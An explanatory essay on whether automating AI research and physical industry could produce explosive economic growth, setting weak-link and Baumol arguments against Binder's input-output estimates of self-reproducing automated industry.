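AI could improve its own technology long before it can do all the work in the economy. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to the efficiency of the software. Writing C for the amount of computing power, R = C · A, and the idea production function becomes:

dA/dt = C^m · A^(m+f)

With C fixed, progress accelerates if m is greater than 1 − f, which means that doubling research effort must eventually more than double software efficiency. The economy-wide estimate of 3.1 for 1 − f would rule out acceleration, while the figure of 0.2 for chips would easily allow it.

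Some AI researchers expect this loop will be enough to transform the whole economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues tested that claim in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025) and developed their answer in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Two kinds of feedback reinforce each other. Better technology speeds up research directly, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

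Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress separately can do so together. Suppose that 1 per cent more research effort eventually improves AI software by 0.8 per cent. The software loop alone then has a gain of 0.8 and dies out. But if a 1 per cent improvement in software also raises output by 0.3 per cent, and developers spend a fixed share of output on computers, research effort rises by 1.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The gain becomes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and progress accelerates.

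In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The result holds even if machines cannot yet do some tasks, provided that automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure assumes that the recent trends continue and that the returns to research hold far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them. The analytical condition is more reliable than the date, because it shows which returns researchers would need to measure.

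Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops would sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are informed guesses, and faster AI progress would not necessarily bring equally fast growth in output.

### Limits on the loop

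Ideas may get harder to find for machines, as they have for people. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why they have got harder for people to find. People need ever longer to learn what others have discovered, which AI might largely avoid. The easiest discoveries may also have been made already, which would make research harder for AI too. Full automation passes the threshold even with very steep diminishing returns, but not if useful ideas run out altogether. In that case m/(1−f) is in effect zero, and growth settles at the steady rate of an economy with fixed technology.

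The incentive to innovate could also weaken. In another model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation takes one step that machines can do and one that needs people. If machines speed up their step enormously, every new product soon loses its market to the next one. Firms then earn too little from an innovation to pay for the human step, and growth tapers off. The problem would disappear if machines could do both steps.

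Experiments take time no matter how many researchers plan them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. The equations behind the explosion condition leave out these delays because they treat each improvement as instantly available for the next round of research.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord discusses a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time until the next. If the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed eventually rises 16-fold a year and never becomes infinite. Ord proves that models of AI capability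 produce infinite growth in a finite time only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely, because some rounds, such as developing a new way to print chips, take decades.

The delays therefore rule out infinite growth but not very fast growth. Ord considers it plausible that AI progress will accelerate as machines take over research, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off. He also doesn't think a model should be discarded because it predicts infinite growth. A curve that heads for infinity may accurately describe several orders of magnitude of progress before it fails, just as an exponential curve describes a growing population until food or space runs short. However, forecasters can't tell from the equations where the curve will start to fail.

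Physical limits on particular technologies could end the acceleration much earlier. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. If production needs both computing and power, slow progress in power limits growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, similar bottlenecks delay explosive growth by about 75 years, according to Markus' Academy, a series of online economics lectures at Princeton.

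## Tasks that resist automation

Economists who expect a slow acceleration think many other tasks could hold back growth in the same way as power generation. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

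The name "weak links" comes from the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The idea draws heavily on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, which he named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

### What unlimited software would add

The standard way to write down weak links is a production function with many tasks:

Y = [Σ a_i · Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

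Y_i is the amount of task i that people or machines do, a_i is the task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, both exponents are negative, so a smaller sum means more output. As the amount of one task grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero, but the other terms don't change, so output remains finite.

Each task's share of the sum equals its share of costs. If tasks with a combined cost share of s become free and unlimited, that share drops out of the sum, and output is multiplied by:

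(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a rise of 2 per cent. The next table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP (software) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One third of GDP (half of all labour) | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
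| Half of GDP | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle row to represent all cognitive work. The published version of Jones's essay apparently uses a lower elasticity. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, Jones calculates that replacing cognitive labour worth half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 per cent, which is the formula's result when σ is 0.2.

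These calculations assume that the replaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment were equally useful in the remaining tasks, making a third of the economy free would raise output by 78 per cent instead of 19, with σ at 0.3. The formula also leaves out any new products that free software might make possible, so it is better read as an estimate of the immediate gain from one input becoming free than as a forecast.

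### Baumol's cost disease

The same effect appears in prices and in the relative size of industries, where economists call it Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has still risen, because otherwise they would have taken other jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

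If an economy employs half its workers in factories and half in care, and factory productivity rises by 5 per cent a year while care productivity does not change, the economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year. After 47 years a factory worker produces ten times as much, and care costs ten times as much relative to goods. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, care now takes 76 per cent of spending and of workers. Factory productivity still rises by 5 per cent a year, but factories are only 24 per cent of the economy, so total growth has fallen to 1.2 per cent a year. After another 47 years it is below 0.5 per cent.

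Free software is the extreme case, because once its price reaches zero, it has no share of spending and further improvements add nothing to GDP.

Baumol's cost disease ends when someone finds a substitute for the service whose productivity grows slowly. Coey (2025) quotes Baumol's remark that sectors differ only in degree, since broadcasts and recordings had become close substitutes for live performance and had made musicians vastly more productive. No such substitute is possible where customers specifically want a human being.

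### Machines and workers in past growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much weak links mattered in the United States. They have revised the paper several times, so the figures here come from the March 2026 draft unless stated otherwise.

In their model a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and completes three units, while a machine costs $50 an hour and completes four. The worker is cheaper, at $10 a unit against $12.50. Once the machine can complete five units an hour, the costs are equal and the firm switches. At that moment it saves nothing. It gains afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. TFP growth is therefore:

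TFP growth = z + l + s_K × (m − l)

Here m is the average growth in machines' productivity at the tasks they do, l is the same for people, z is all other progress, and s_K is capital's share of income.

To estimate these terms, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines took over tasks. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates. It estimated that the automated share in US private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year.

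When people do fewer tasks, there are more workers for each one. With σ at 0.3, a 1 per cent fall in the share of human tasks makes labour about 1.43 per cent more effective. The share fell by 1.7 per cent a year, which added 2.4 points to annual growth in the effectiveness of labour. Measured growth was only 2.3 per cent, so z and l together contributed about −0.1 points. Since TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

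This is a lower bound if, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the tasks that firms automate use on average at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, which implies that machines first take over the tasks that people do slowly. If firms had instead automated the tasks that needed little labour, the concentration effect would be smaller.

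The table shows the results by industry. The last column is the minimum share of TFP growth that would have been lost if firms had automated no more tasks after the first year but machines and people had still improved at their actual rates.

| Industry and period | Yearly fall in the share of human tasks | Machines' lead in productivity growth | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
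| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail, 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

If automation had stopped in 1950, machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks. Their share of income would have fallen from about 35 per cent to almost nothing, and their contribution to growth would have fallen with it. The loss of growth is larger for private business than for the individual industries, partly because the hypothetical freeze starts 37 years earlier than in four of those industries.

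The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on the AI tool's estimates of when machines took over tasks. If machines had taken over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the minimum share of growth lost would fall to about 3 per cent. With the original dates but an elasticity of 0.1, the share lost would be 57 per cent. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. They have since explained the method in more detail, but nobody has yet checked the dates against a separate historical record.

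### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which firms spend a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines quickly, but improve people by only 0.5 per cent a year. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. The model ranks tasks by how hard they are for machines. Nobody can tell from past data what will happen to the hardest ones, so Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

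If machines keep improving at the historical pace of private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. The model also assumes population growth of 1 per cent a year, which would add another percentage point to the growth of total output. The three possibilities for the hardest tasks give almost identical results for about 75 years.

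In a simulation that starts in 2020, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. US income per person has not grown at 4 per cent a year since 2020, so the simulation is better read as showing that income would become infinite about 40 years after all machines begin to improve that fast, whenever that happens.

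Both simulations include the research feedback that determines whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate that its loop gain is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. The private-business economy falls just short of an explosion, but its growth would eventually reach 19 per cent a year. The rise is slow because a gain close to one barely accelerates growth.

The results have changed from draft to draft, and in May 2026 Jones presented newer simulations. A dash means the version gives no figure.

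| Result | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in productivity growth | At least 5 points | At least 3 points | – |
| TFP growth lost without automation after 1950 | Essentially all | 87% | – |
| Extra income in 2060 if the past continues | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | – | Almost 10% | 13% |

The simulation based on the past has been fairly stable, but the one based on computers is more sensitive. In the March version, it put income in 2050 at 7.4 times what it would be on the old trend, and in the May version at 23.5 times.

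### Why the last tasks decide the date

In this model, growth depends on how fast the share of tasks done by humans falls in percentage terms. When σ is 0.3 and machines are plentiful, halving that share raises output about 2.7-fold, whether it falls from 20 per cent of tasks to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Automating the last few per cent of tasks can therefore raise output by as large a factor as all the automation before it.

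According to the AI tool's estimates, people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. If that share kept falling by 1.7 per cent a year, it would take 173 years to reach 1 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, about the computer industry's rate, it would take 74 years, and at 20 per cent a year about 14. The share reaches this level sooner in the simulations than at the first two rates because the rate of decline rises as output and research grow.

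If the share of tasks done by people fell from 19 per cent to 3 per cent and stayed there, labour would become about 14 times as effective. The economy could therefore expand a great deal before growth slowed to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5 per cent a year in the model.

Jones expects the hardest tasks to take decades to automate, and gives self-driving cars as an example. In 2005, driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Driving is only one task, so it does not show how long a more general machine would take to develop.

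### How strongly tasks depend on each other

Few economists have measured σ directly. Most estimates measure the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of the literature with a mean of 0.3, and individual estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, firms can respond to higher wages by using more machines in tasks that machines already do, or by automating new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, so σ should be lower than these estimates, which is why Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3.

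They also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. This is what we would expect if the elasticity were below one, since something that becomes abundant should then earn a smaller share. The share reflects both cheaper computing and the spread of computers to new tasks, so it does not give a value for σ. Other changes, such as firms renting computing from cloud companies, could also affect the share.

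Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson find that uneven innovation among suppliers slowed productivity growth in American manufacturing. Their study is summarised in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. A manufacturer gains less from better electronics if its valves have not improved. Their model implies that if the ten fastest-improving industries had improved 20 per cent more slowly, and the slower half had improved faster, manufacturing TFP would have grown 0.6 points a year faster between 1997 and 2007. The estimate comes from a model rather than an experiment, but it supports the view that inputs are complements.

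Links between tasks also matter within a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that workers are more likely to leave a step to AI when AI also does the neighbouring steps. The gain from automation therefore depends on whether the suitable steps are next to each other, as well as on how many there are. This fits the experience of radiologists. There are more of them than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought hospitals should stop training them, and they are paid more, partly because they do more than read scans.

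This evidence makes an elasticity below one plausible for existing technology, but it cannot fix the number precisely. The exact value matters because, in the table of free tasks, making half the economy free raises output by 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.2 and doubles it at 0.5.

### Can research be aimed at the bottlenecks?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would direct research at whatever was holding production back. Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns, which gives firms a reason to do this research.

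Farboodi and colleagues model how this could work when machines learn from data. If tasks are complements, firms put a disproportionate amount of capital into the tasks with the least data. Machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at those they already do, and the spread of automation eventually outweighs Baumol's effect. The last human tasks still disappear slowly.

But firms have always had this incentive, and the historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year already reflects their efforts. The lagging suppliers that Acemoglu and colleagues describe held back manufacturing for at least a decade, even though their customers would have paid for better parts. Coey's objection would change the forecast much only if AI made research on difficult tasks more successful than it has been, not just better targeted.

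### AI as a new kind of worker

Coey also suggests treating AI as a third input, digital labour, which firms can accumulate like capital but use like workers. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, makes a stronger version of this argument. It predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy instead of people, and growth would reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

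Adding a digital worker to Jones and Tonetti's model changes little by itself, because the model already lets machines replace people completely within a task, and in one of its three cases machines do everything. The timing would change, however. In the model, machines take over tasks gradually, starting with the easiest, whereas a general-purpose robot could take over most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

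The evidence for such a robot by 2030 is indirect. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that AI can complete ever longer tasks, and Bayesian Investor assumes that this trend will extend to physical work. The blogger also notes that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. That is a fair criticism of using the data to predict the pace of automation, but it is not evidence for any particular faster pace.

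Complete automation alone would not be enough for growth of 30 per cent a year. In the simple model where machines do all the work, an economy with capital worth three years of output falls just short of that rate even if people save all their income. Bayesian Investor's forecast therefore also needs capital to become much more productive, or research done by machines to bring rapid progress.

The two simulations both use an elasticity of 0.3 but reach very different results. This suggests that Jones's slow growth has other important causes besides the low elasticity, although Bayesian Investor attributes it almost entirely to that. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the loop gain for private business from about 1 to 1.3, while raising the yearly fall in human tasks from 1.7 to 4 per cent increases it from about 1 to about 2.

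### Whether the past is a guide

Coey's broadest objection is that AI may change the parameters that Jones and Tonetti take from history. For example, it could help scientists combine earlier discoveries, so that the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise less steeply. *Explosive Growth from Substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point about the Industrial Revolution. It argues that rapid replacement of labour is an obvious way for AI to cause explosive growth, and that today's growth rate is very weak evidence about how near such growth is.

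The private-business simulation has a loop gain of 0.95, so close to one that a slightly faster rate of automation would turn steady growth into an explosion. The date of the explosion is much less sensitive to such changes. If AI reduced 1 − f, the measure of how steeply ideas get harder to find, from 3 to 2, the gain would rise to about 1.4, but Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the time to infinity would still give about 120 years from a starting growth rate of 2 per cent. Reducing 1 − f to 1 would give about 27 years. Moderate errors in the past parameters would therefore not change the next few decades very much, but they could change a lot if AI made research several times more productive at the margin.

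Coey also suggests that people and machines may do the hardest tasks together. In the model, computers never make workers better at their own tasks, so people improve by only 0.5 per cent a year. If AI helped teachers or electricians to improve by 2 per cent a year, growth could stay at 2 per cent even if some tasks always needed people. That would prevent stagnation but would not produce explosive growth.

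### Moving people to the unfinished work

Binder argues that a few tasks only humans can do would slow growth less than they seem to, because people could move into them. If machines did 19 of every 20 tasks, all workers could do the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Binder expects that machines could probably do the last task by then.

Binder's arithmetic is sound, and the weak-link model gives at least as large a gain. Suppose people do every task at first, and machines then take over 95 per cent of them and become practically unlimited. Output rises 20-fold if tasks cannot replace each other at all, as Binder says, and 72-fold if σ is 0.3. The gain comes from labour concentrating on the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti use the same mechanism in their growth accounts, so the disagreement is mostly about speed. A 20-fold rise means growth of 35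 per cent a year if it takes ten years, 6 per cent if it takes 50 and 2 per cent if it takes 150.

It also matters whether people can do the remaining task. A displaced accountant could soon carry materials on a building site, but would need years of training to rewire the building. If only a fifth of the workforce could do the twentieth task, and those people already spent a quarter of their time on it, production could rise at most fourfold before more people had to train.

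Binder's argument is stronger for factories than for the whole economy, where people may still want human carers and singers. If machines could do every task in mining, construction and manufacturing, physical output could multiply while Baumol's cost disease kept measured GDP growth much lower. The weak links that matter for physical output are those in making more machines.

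## How fast automated industry could copy itself

If machines could do all the work in mining, manufacturing and construction, industry could grow as fast as it could make more of its own equipment. Some researchers have estimated this rate from records of what industries use, without combining all capital or output into a single total. Their estimates are much higher than the growth rates in most growth models.

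### Input-output tables and von Neumann's growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. His tables show what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for war. The US Census Bureau still surveys businesses every five years to update the tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017.

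The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In a simple example, an economy produces only machines and steel, and each new machine takes two tonnes of steel to make. One machine in a workshop can make one new machine a year, and one machine in a steelworks can make four tonnes of steel a year. The machines run without operators, and a tenth of them wear out each year.

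Suppose this economy has 150 machines, with 100 in workshops and 50 in steelworks. The steelworks make 200 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the workshops to make 100 machines. Fifteen of these replace worn-out machines and 85 add to the stock, which grows at a rate of 85/150, or 0.567 a year. Because new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles every 15 months.

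The same answer comes from two equations, where M is the number of machines made in a year, S is the tonnes of steel and g is the growth rate:

M = (g + 0.1) × (M + 0.25·S)

S = 2M

The first equation sets the output of machines equal to what both industries need to grow and to replace worn-out machines. Substituting the second equation gives 1 = 1.5 × (g + 0.1), so g is 0.567.

The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of industries. If 120 of the 150 machines were in workshops and 30 in steelworks, there would be steel for only 60 new machines a year, and growth would start at 0.30. With hundreds of industries, the calculation likewise finds the one mix in which every industry can grow at the same rate, and that rate is the maximum self-reproduction rate.

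If robots have to run the machines, the economy must make the robots too. If every machine needed a robot that took a tenth as much steel and machine time to make as the machine itself, growth would fall from 0.567 to 0.51. If the robot took as much steel and machine time as the machine, growth would fall to 0.23.

### Why Binder counts physical output

Binder does not use GDP because rapid industrial growth would change prices drastically, and measured growth would then depend on which prices statisticians used, as in the earlier example of manufactured goods and personal care. Binder argues that military power, jobs and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds rather than on what the goods sell for.

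Physical output is also hard to measure, because tonnes of steel and numbers of microchips cannot be added together without prices. The input-output tables record purchases in dollars, which Binder uses as a stand-in for quantities. When an economy grows at its maximum rate, every industry grows equally fast, so any set of prices gives the same total growth. While the mix of industries is still changing, the choice of prices affects the result, so the second part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size.

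More steel and machinery might also benefit people less than the growth rate suggests. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* points out that as people get richer, they spend more on light, valuable goods such as medical devices. Research and design may limit the supply of these goods more than factory capacity does.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

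The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) contains the calculation behind Binder's essay. For 398 US industries, Binder combined the 2017 table of purchases with official estimates of each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder also added the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms depend on, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The calculation assumes that machines replace all workers but every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods, with no new technology beyond what replacing the workers requires.

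The results depend on how intensively factories run, which Binder took from a Census Bureau survey. The survey asks manufacturers how much they could make at full capacity and in an emergency such as a war, when plants would run day and night with stops for maintenance. The table gives continuous annual growth rates.

| Use of plant | Free labour | Robots and computing at estimated cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
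|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with normal stops | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year, without stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At the estimated cost, output would double every 15 months if plants ran as much as they do now, and every ten and a half months if they ran around the clock. A hundredfold expansion would take about eight years at current use and six years around the clock, or 14 and ten years at ten times the cost. Scarcer resources, construction delays and people's own consumption would slow growth in every case.

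The estimated cost of a robot body is $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The price of mass-produced cars, which use similar parts, suggests $30,000 is possible, but Binder says humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

For computing, Binder uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10^15 calculations a second would be enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than 100 workers. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, which is wider than the tenfold case in the table covers.

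Expensive robots slow growth less than one might expect because most of the capital that automated industry has to reproduce is buildings and machinery. In the mix of industries that grows fastest, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. These three industries, together with fabricated metals, electronics and motor vehicles, would make up 62 per cent of output, compared with about 10 per cent today. Robot manufacturing would make up 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because relative prices would change.

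Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, the rates average 0.54 and range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States rate is also 0.54, a little below the 0.61 from its more detailed tables. The United Kingdom's rate of 0.92 reflects faulty capital data. Ireland's rate of 1.14 comes from multinational companies that book profits there, which makes Irish output look large next to the machines actually in the country. Dollar values can therefore distort a calculation meant to describe physical production.

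The calculation assumes an economy that machines already run, so it provides no evidence on whether or when anyone will build such machines. Binder acknowledges this, and says that forecasts of slow growth are in effect forecasts that full automation will not happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

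Today's economy makes far too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to grow at the maximum rate. Binder models the transition to that rate separately and finds that it takes several years.

### Why the rates exceed those of the AK model

In the AK model, a fully automated economy with capital worth three years of output and 5 per cent wear a year grows by 28 per cent a year even if people save everything. To reach a continuous rate of 0.56, capital would have to be worth no more than 1.6 years of output, and to reach 0.79, no more than 1.2 years.

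Binder's economy needs less capital mainly because an economy growing as fast as possible would build very few houses, shops and hospitals, which make up much of a country's capital but do not produce machines. Forethought calculates that US manufacturing in 2022 added value equal to a little under half the value of the physical capital it used, compared with a third in the AK example. Running plants day and night also gets more output from each machine.

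The other difference is that Binder's maximum assumes the economy reinvests all its output, whereas people now consume about four fifths of what they produce. If capital were worth 1.6 years of output but people saved only a quarter of their income, the AK formula would give growth of 10 per cent a year. Present-day saving is a poor guide to saving under full automation, since extra factories are now of little use without workers to run them. But the high growth rates require both full automation and owners who choose to reinvest far more than people do today.

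### Redesigned production

Firms chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder expects considerably faster growth if an automated economy can redesign those methods, even using only current or past techniques. Binder's central range is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which would double output every four to eight months.

Some equipment and services are needed only to support human workers. A mining company, for example, pays for offices, payroll systems, vehicles with driver's cabs and workers' lunches. Without these, and after allowing for construction delays, Binder's rate is 0.88. Binder considers this the most reliable of the changes.

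Producers could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the total for almost all of its life. Better management could bring average plants closer to the best ones. And since robots and computing would cost about 8 per cent of a worker's present wage, it would be cheaper to use more labour and less machinery. All these changes together raise the rate to about 1.3.

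Old production methods could help for the same reason. Binder calculated the free-labour rate from US tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since. Firms had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. With nearly free labour, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers could be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

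Binder identified 97 products similar enough to compare and used a computer to choose the cheapest method for each from those used in five different years. Combining this with the other changes gives rates of up to 1.84. These figures are much less certain than the estimate based on 2017 methods, because they rely on comparing goods made 70 years apart. Binder's estimates of how readily firms swap machines for labour also come from small changes in wages, but the calculation applies them to a fall of more than 90 per cent.

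### The energy payback limit

New technology could speed up growth further, so Binder also looked for a physical limit. Building a power system takes energy, and the system cannot grow until it has produced enough to build more of itself. The time this takes is its energy payback time, and it limits the growth of the whole economy:

maximum continuous growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, after ten days it has produced as much energy as went into making it. An economy that runs on such panels could not double in less than about a week, even if it needed no energy for anything else.

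In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an automated economy that no longer has equipment made for human workers, ignoring construction delays. This economy can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with its existing energy supply, but at only 0.48 if electricity from today's solar farms replaces fossil fuels. Solar farms take about 1.6 years to return what the electricity industry puts into them, much longer than machine tools or steel.

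Binder then designed a solar power system for fast reproduction, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. It only has to last one year instead of the usual 25, so it needs much less material. The panels are thin plastic films containing perovskites, which are light-absorbing crystals, and robots would unroll them and staple them to the ground. Cheap batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

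Building factories also takes energy. In a fast-growing economy the factories are always new, so each has made relatively few products over which to spread that energy. Including the factories and the time to build them, the shortest doubling time is 16 days for this design and between nine and 23 days across the four designs Binder considered. The doubling time stays below about a month even if every step in the supply chain adds 12 days of transport and waiting.

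These numbers are limits on one part of the economy, not forecasts for the whole. Nobody makes the required perovskite cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. If energy were free but other technology stayed the same, Binder's maximum rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could be a tighter limit than energy.

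### From AI-directed workers to robots

Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 research note for Forethought estimates how much output could rise while AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each person advice. They estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. People who lost office jobs would move into manual work, doubling the number of workers there. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to ten. In Forethought's forum version of the note, this takes a few years.

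The tenfold figure is probably too high. Some firms are more productive because they have better workers, so the gains from better workers and better firms overlap. More workers also need more machines. If the stock of machines stays fixed, a standard Cobb–Douglas function with a one-third share for capital implies that doubling both the number of workers and their productivity raises output 2.5-fold rather than fourfold. This cuts the total gain from 12-fold to about 7.5-fold. Binder is also more cautious about firms, and assumes that AI could remove only about a third of the productivity differences between plants.

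Davidson and Hadshar expect that once robots can do the physical work, their number will double about every year. In one of their two methods, they compare the value that manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Running factories at night and managing them better could cut this to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar then calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes manufacturers can spread the cost of their factories over many years. If robots doubled every year, the factories would have to pay for themselves much sooner, and building factories in weeks would be very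 expensive. For these reasons, they raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost. They trust this method less than the other one, and elsewhere in the note they describe the likely doubling time more loosely as a few years.

Growth would then accelerate if robots became cheaper to make, since halving their cost doubles the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar infer how fast this might happen from experience curves, which show how much unit costs fall as production grows. In the economy as a whole, it took about three doublings of production to halve costs. Some industries needed up to ten doublings, while computer chips needed only 0.2. They expect robots to need between one and five.

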